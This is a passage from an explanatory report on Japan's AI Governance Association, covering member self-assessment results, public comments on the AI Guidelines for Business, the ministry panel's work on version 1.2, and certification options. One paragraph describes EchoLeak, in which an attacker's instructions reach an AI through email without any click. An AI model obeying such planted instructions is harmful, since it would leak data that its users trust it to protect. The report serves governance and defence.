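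Among specific risks, companies had made more progress on personal data and copyright than on defences against misuse and attack. AIGA points out that the law already covers personal data and copyright. A legal department that has handled personal data for years can extend its procedures to AI, but few companies have had a similar team ready to defend a language model against hidden instructions. One respondent had analysed how criminals might use its AI to make deepfakes, spread false information or commit other offences, but was still discussing a filter to detect problematic inputs and outputs.

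Checks after launch and verification by outsiders also lagged. One company assessed risk only during planning and before launch, and was still considering regular reviews of systems in operation. Another kept logs that both it and its customers could inspect, and met with them regularly to discuss how the system was running. Sakuma presented these same two answers in July and December, so they do not show whether the gap narrowed between the rounds.

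AIGA attributes the pattern to companies applying their existing control processes to AI. Sakuma put it more bluntly in July, saying that many companies had finished building their organisation "in form". A company can appoint a responsible executive and adopt a policy in a few months by adapting what it already has, but defending and monitoring a system takes specialist skills and continues for as long as the system runs.

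AIGA expects the weaker areas to improve as companies' uses of AI mature and it becomes clearer which measures each one needs. That is plausible for low-risk uses, where a company can learn from experience that, for example, its meeting summaries need checking, and early mistakes will do it little harm. Learning from experience is a poor approach for systems that speak directly to customers, because the mistakes would harm those customers.

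Some members already have such systems. All 37 companies in the September round used generative AI, and nine had at least one use in which AI output reached people outside the company without a human checking or correcting it. In April, ten of 35 did. Without a reviewer, these companies have to rely on testing, filters and monitoring, which include the controls that lagged across the whole group. Sakuma's presentations don't score these companies separately, so their defences may be stronger than average. Any company in this position should look at its scores for accuracy, bias, misuse, attack and continuous risk management before its mean, since a company with excellent rules and hardly any technical defence could still have a mean of 2.5.

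## Following and shaping public rules, and obtaining outside certification

The Navi points companies to public guidance, and AIGA also tries to influence that guidance. When a ministry publishes a draft, AIGA surveys its members and combines their answers into a public comment. It also makes its own proposals. According to its autumn 2024 deck, AIGA commented in February 2024 on the draft AI Guidelines for Business and on the cultural affairs agency's paper about AI and copyright, submitted an opinion to the ruling party's AI team in April, commented on revising the personal data law in July, and made a policy proposal on AI regulation in October.

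The October proposal drew on a member survey about regulation. At the time, a government panel was considering whether Japan needed an AI law, and its interim report led to the AI Promotion Act. The deck gives the proposal's subject but not its demands, so it doesn't show whether the act met any of them.

### What the ministries did with AIGA's comments

The communications and economy ministries took comments on the draft Guidelines from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. In their published replies, the ministries name AIGA beside several points, nearly always with other organisations.

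| Point listed under AIGA and others | Ministries' response |
|---|---|
| Non-binding guidance should not tell companies they have a duty to use AI to improve society | Softened the sentence, so that companies should "be conscious of" using AI this way |
| The account of AI's early history is inaccurate in places | Reworded it |
| The risk-based approach needs a clearer description | Changed the text of one diagram and noted the rest |
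| Developer, provider and user do not match the categories used abroad | Noted for later revisions |
| Ministries should consult affected businesses before each update | Noted for later revisions |
| Guidance should cover methods of assessing AI, from management systems to the behaviour of models | Noted for later revisions |

Each row merges several submissions, so AIGA may not have made every point exactly as worded here. The ministries were willing to change sentences but postponed any changes that affected the Guidelines' structure.

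The complaint about categories is an example. International discussions often distinguish a deployer, which puts an AI system into service, from the people who use it. Japan's "user" category includes some deployers, so a company operating in several countries has to classify itself twice. The ministries kept the three Japanese roles, and two years later their advisers were again discussing whether they still worked.

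### Sakuma's seat on the ministry's panel

Sakuma can raise such points directly as a member of the communications ministry's AI governance panel, which discusses each revision of the Guidelines. The ministry's August 2026 list has 32 members, with J-AISI among the observers. Other members with ties to AIGA include Takafumi Ochiai, who contributed to its strategy report, and an employee of KDDI, which has a seat on AIGA's board. Sakuma previously worked on AI and data rules at the economy ministry, and Sakuma's November 2025 presentation also lists a role as an adviser on data policy at the Cabinet Secretariat.

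The panel met three times between December 2025 and March 2026 to prepare version 1.2. At the first meeting, recorded in *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 AIガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要* (2025), Sakuma asked for explicit text on which databases an AI agent may access, because of EchoLeak, a vulnerability reported in June 2025. EchoLeak let an attacker's instructions reach the AI without anyone clicking a link, so employees could not prevent an attack by avoiding links in malicious emails. The damage then depends on what the AI has permission to open.

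The panel also discussed how companies should rank risks. The ministry's paper for the meeting offered two methods. One multiplies the severity of a harm by how widely it spreads, and the other multiplies the loss from an accident by its probability. AIGA's AI-RA-ROIC formula calculates expected loss the second way.

Sakuma broadly supported the ministry's approach but pointed out that a violation of outsiders' human rights may not be as easy to include in such a calculation as a malfunction that reduces sales. Companies could neglect such violations because they don't affect short-term revenue. AIGA's formula has the same weakness. The ministry's first method handles these harms better because it doesn't require a price or a probability, though the paper acknowledges that the scores are partly subjective. Sakuma also wanted companies to weigh risks against benefits, as AIGA's report does.

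In February, Sakuma presented the Navi as an example of the Guidelines in use. AIGA collects members' scores, finds the weak areas and holds study sessions on them. According to *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 AIガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026), the panel's chair, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, praised AIGA for letting companies consult each other anonymously. He thought such exchanges could produce shared standards where no official ones exist.

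Sakuma then asked the ministry to define "dependence" carefully if it decided to cover emotional reliance on chatbots. The Guidelines already used the word to mean trusting a machine's judgement too much. A company could train its staff to double-check a chatbot's answers and still have customers who treat the chatbot as their closest friend. Sakuma thought such attachment had both good and bad sides and did not ask for new text immediately.

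At the same meeting, Sakuma welcomed a clarification that fine-tuning (further training an existing model on one's own data) is a developer's activity. Companies had often told AIGA that they did not know which of the three roles they had. Sakuma suggested a flowchart, and wanted future guidance to recognise that a firm which only fine-tunes a model knows much less about it than the firm that built it.

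Agents make the division even harder. Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, observed that an agent may change its behaviour while in use, and asked whether periodic audits were enough without real-time technical monitoring. Fujimoto, a ministry official, replied that the provider's responsibilities could grow too large under the present scheme, and that the ministry might separate out operation or add a fourth role, the "AI operator". Hirano agreed that the boundaries were blurring but warned that the AI Promotion Act also assumes three roles. For now, a company that runs an agent built by someone else has to work out its duties under the existing three roles.

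At the March meeting, AIGA presented a 2025 survey of 115 member companies on AI use they might not know of. Of the 47 that gave valid answers, about 90% could not tell whether outside partners or clients were using AI, according to *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). Companies that had done more on governance were more likely to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Sakuma concluded that a complete inventory is unrealistic and that companies should focus on finding the uses that could do serious harm. This goal is more modest than the inventory in AIGA's strategy report and probably more achievable.

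Other members raised concerns that AIGA's representative did not. Tamayo Kimura of the consumer federation Shufuren wanted companies to delete data they no longer needed, so that nobody could use it for improper profiling. Noriko Kondo, who works on technology for older people, worried about older and teenage users and about harmful content.

### What version 1.2 changed

Many companies know of the Guidelines but don't use them. In October 2025 the ministry surveyed members of five industry associations, including AIGA. Of those that replied, 81% knew of the Guidelines and 46% used them, most often to write or update internal rules. At the March meeting Toshiya Jitsuzumi, also of Chuo University, warned against treating these figures as typical, because the ministry had surveyed the companies it most wanted to reach.

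Comparing years can also mislead. The ministry reported that company-wide use had risen from 19% to 35%, but its earlier survey, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), went to only three associations, and AIGA was not one of them. Adding AIGA, an association devoted to AI governance, could have raised the figure even if no company had changed its practice.

The ministries considered more than 150 comments for version 1.2 and made changes in six areas:

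- new technology, mainly AI agents and physical AI
- the description of risks and how to rank them
- the boundaries between developers, providers and users
- terms such as "training" and "inference"
- ease of use, with a separate guide and a chatbot
- recent laws, international agreements and examples from companies

AIGA's contribution is documented in one place, a footnote in the economy ministry's appendix to version 1.2 (2026). The footnote cites AIGA's strategy report as a reference on the risk-based approach, next to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Digital Agency slides from 10 March 2026 also name the report among the additions, and Fujimoto said that the ministry might use it more in future guidance for users. The citation introduces AIGA's method to companies that aren't members, but it doesn't show that AIGA was the source of the surrounding text, since companies in the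 ministry's survey and other panel members had also asked for help with ranking risks.

The other changes that Sakuma supported did not come from AIGA either. The ministry's paper for that meeting had already proposed the chatbot and web version that Sakuma recommended to make the Guidelines easier to search. It had also suggested giving agents only the permissions they need.

### What a company should check about its agents

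Version 1.2 describes an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts with at least limited autonomy towards a particular goal. "Agentic AI" is a broader term for systems in which several agents make decisions and act together. "Physical AI", such as a warehouse robot, acts in the real world through machinery.

The new text on risk reflects agents' ability to act, since an agent can order goods or delete files by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a false statement. In a summary for clients, the law firm Kitahama Partners (北浜法律事務所, 2026) also lists more routes for attackers, leaks of confidential data through connections to outside services, and greater difficulty in finding out what went wrong.

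Suppose the insurer lets an agent read claims, approve small ones and pay them. It should now check four things.

First, the insurer's role may have changed. If it fine-tuned the model on old claims, it is a developer as well as a user. The appendix has separate parts for management, developers, providers and users, and it should read each part that applies to it.

The insurer should then decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. Version 1.2 calls for companies to sort decisions by importance and gives sample criteria. It does not call for approval of every action, which would remove much of the point of having an agent. The insurer might let the agent pay for a cracked window but require a person to confirm any refusal, because a wrong refusal could leave a family without money for repairs. A limit on total daily payments would also help.

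The agent needs to read the claim and the policy, but probably not other customers' medical records. The ministry's December 2025 draft also proposed limits on outside connections, regular review of the agent's activity logs, and rules on how long it keeps information. Without such rules, a false detail saved from one claim could affect later decisions.

The insurer should also look at its contract with any vendor. Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, told the panel in December that human approval means different things for providers and users. The user's employee makes the decision, but the provider has to offer a service and a contract that allow the employee to make it. The insurer's approval rule has no effect if the vendor's agent pays claims without pausing for approval.

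These checks are voluntary but could still matter in court. Kitahama Partners warns that a company may strengthen a claim against itself after an accident if it skips risk analysis, or if it sees a serious risk and does not require human approval. Kozuka argued in March that a developer that followed steps society accepts as proper should not be found negligent, and that the Guidelines can help define those steps. There are few court decisions on AI to test either view.

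Hirano also thinks the AI Promotion Act has some legal weight. Under Article 7, businesses using AI "must cooperate" with government measures, while citizens and research bodies need only try to. The government has described the businesses' duty as a duty to make an effort, so Hirano's point concerns the stronger wording for businesses, not penalties.

In March 2026 the Cabinet Office was also drafting a code on intellectual property and transparency for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Companies would either comply with each principle or explain publicly why they did not. They would be expected to publish a summary of specified information and, in certain cases, to say whether they had trained on a particular web page. The insurer could count as a provider under the draft because of its public chatbot, although only the model's developer might know whether a page had been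 used in training.

### J-AISI's manual for the same companies

J-AISI, which took part in AIGA's founding symposium, also advises companies on organising AI governance. Its March 2026 manual recommends a chief AI officer who reports directly to the chief executive and is supported by a governance office and a committee drawn from the legal, security, personnel and business departments. The manual offers simpler structures for medium-sized companies and start-ups.

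AIGA's strategy report helps executives choose projects, while the manual explains who then does the work and in what order. The manual's sample first-year plan sets aside the first 90 days for setting up the organisation and reviewing current practice. Pilots run from day 121 to day 180, and preparation for certification begins on day 271.

A company could use the Navi for that initial review, but the manual does not list it as a reference framework. The six frameworks listed are the AI Guidelines for Business, two American government documents, the EU AI Act and two international standards. AIGA and J-AISI do not appear to have published anything together as of December 2026. AIGA's joint research on AI-generated content is with a private body, the Trust & Safety Association.

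### Certification by an outsider

A self-assessment such as the Navi is of limited use to a customer or business partner, and third-party certification adds an outside check. AIGA's working group on certification published a discussion paper in June 2024, after surveying all members and interviewing some in depth. The paper set out possible schemes and examined what developers, providers and users each needed from one. AIGA's deck does not list those needs, but the 2025 survey on unseen AI suggests one. A company that cannot see how its partners use AI might accept a certificate as partial evidence that someone has checked that use.

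AIGA does not appear to have set up its own certification scheme. Companies in Japan can choose between an international standard and a simpler Japanese certificate.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | C certification |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A full management system for AI, including internal audits and reviews by management | Four core elements of AI governance |
| Who checks | A certification body | The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), after an approved consultant has helped the company prepare |
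| Which companies it suits | Those that can maintain a full system or need an internationally recognised standard | Those building their first system, of any size |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Japan has adopted it as a national standard, JIS Q 42001. A certification body examines the company, and an accreditation body examines the certification body, so buyers do not have to investigate every certifier. In Japan the accreditation body is ISMS-AC, which has covered AI management systems since July 2025 (郡司 2026, *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要*).

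Small companies can meet the standard. The first in Japan to do so was Godot, a start-up founded in 2022 whose AI helps local governments encourage residents to have health checks. Its chief technology officer, 鈴井 (2026), describes the process in *AIMSを通じたAIガバナンスの「実装」*. Godot obtained its certificate in April 2025, three months before ISMS-AC began accrediting certifiers for AI. A firm that sells AI has more reason to get certified than a retailer that uses AI to summarise meetings.

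JDLA designed C ("core") certification, launched in 2026, for companies that don't know where to begin. In the Nikkei Business interview, Matsuo lists its four criteria: the company knows what AI it uses, has an organisation to deal with the risks, assesses those risks and responds to them. C certification does not require the internal audits and management reviews of ISO/IEC 42001. Each certificate covers one legal entity, so a parent company's certificate does not extend to its subsidiaries.

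An applicant first works with an approved consulting company, which reviews its current practice and helps it fill gaps. JDLA then examines the application and decides. The consultants are themselves JDLA members, so the association has a commercial reason to attract applicants as well as a duty to reject weak ones. Published rejection rates, or occasional checks by someone outside JDLA, would make the certificate more convincing, but the interview mentions neither.

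The first criterion also covers only part of the problem that AIGA's survey found. A company that knows every AI tool its own staff use may still not know that a contractor is putting the company's customer data into a chatbot. To find out, it would have to ask the contractor or make disclosure a term of the contract.

Neither certificate shows that a particular AI system works well. An insurer could hold both while its claims chatbot gives wrong advice about flood damage, because the examiners look at how the company finds and handles such errors rather than checking every answer. Matsuo makes the more limited claim that a certified company can show after an accident that it knew where it was using AI and had controls in place.

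Fumio Shimpo of Keio University proposes closing this gap in *AI規正論2.0* (新保) with an "integrated certification" that would cover both the product and the organisation's management. The 2024 comment listed under AIGA and the software industry group BSA also asked for work on both kinds of assessment. J-AISI also has a group on conformity assessment, which issued *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価SWG） 2025年度活動報告書* (2026) in April. Testing a product is harder than reviewing an organisation because an update can change the product after it passes.

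In 2026, AIGA partnered with GARP, whose certificate shows that an individual, rather than a company, has studied AI risk. This could help with the shortage of defined skills found through the Navi. An insurer starting from nothing might train a few staff this way, use the Navi to find its weakest areas, and apply for C certification once it has an inventory and someone in charge. ISO/IEC 42001 makes sense later, if customers ask for it or the insurer's use of AI has grown enough to need regular audits.
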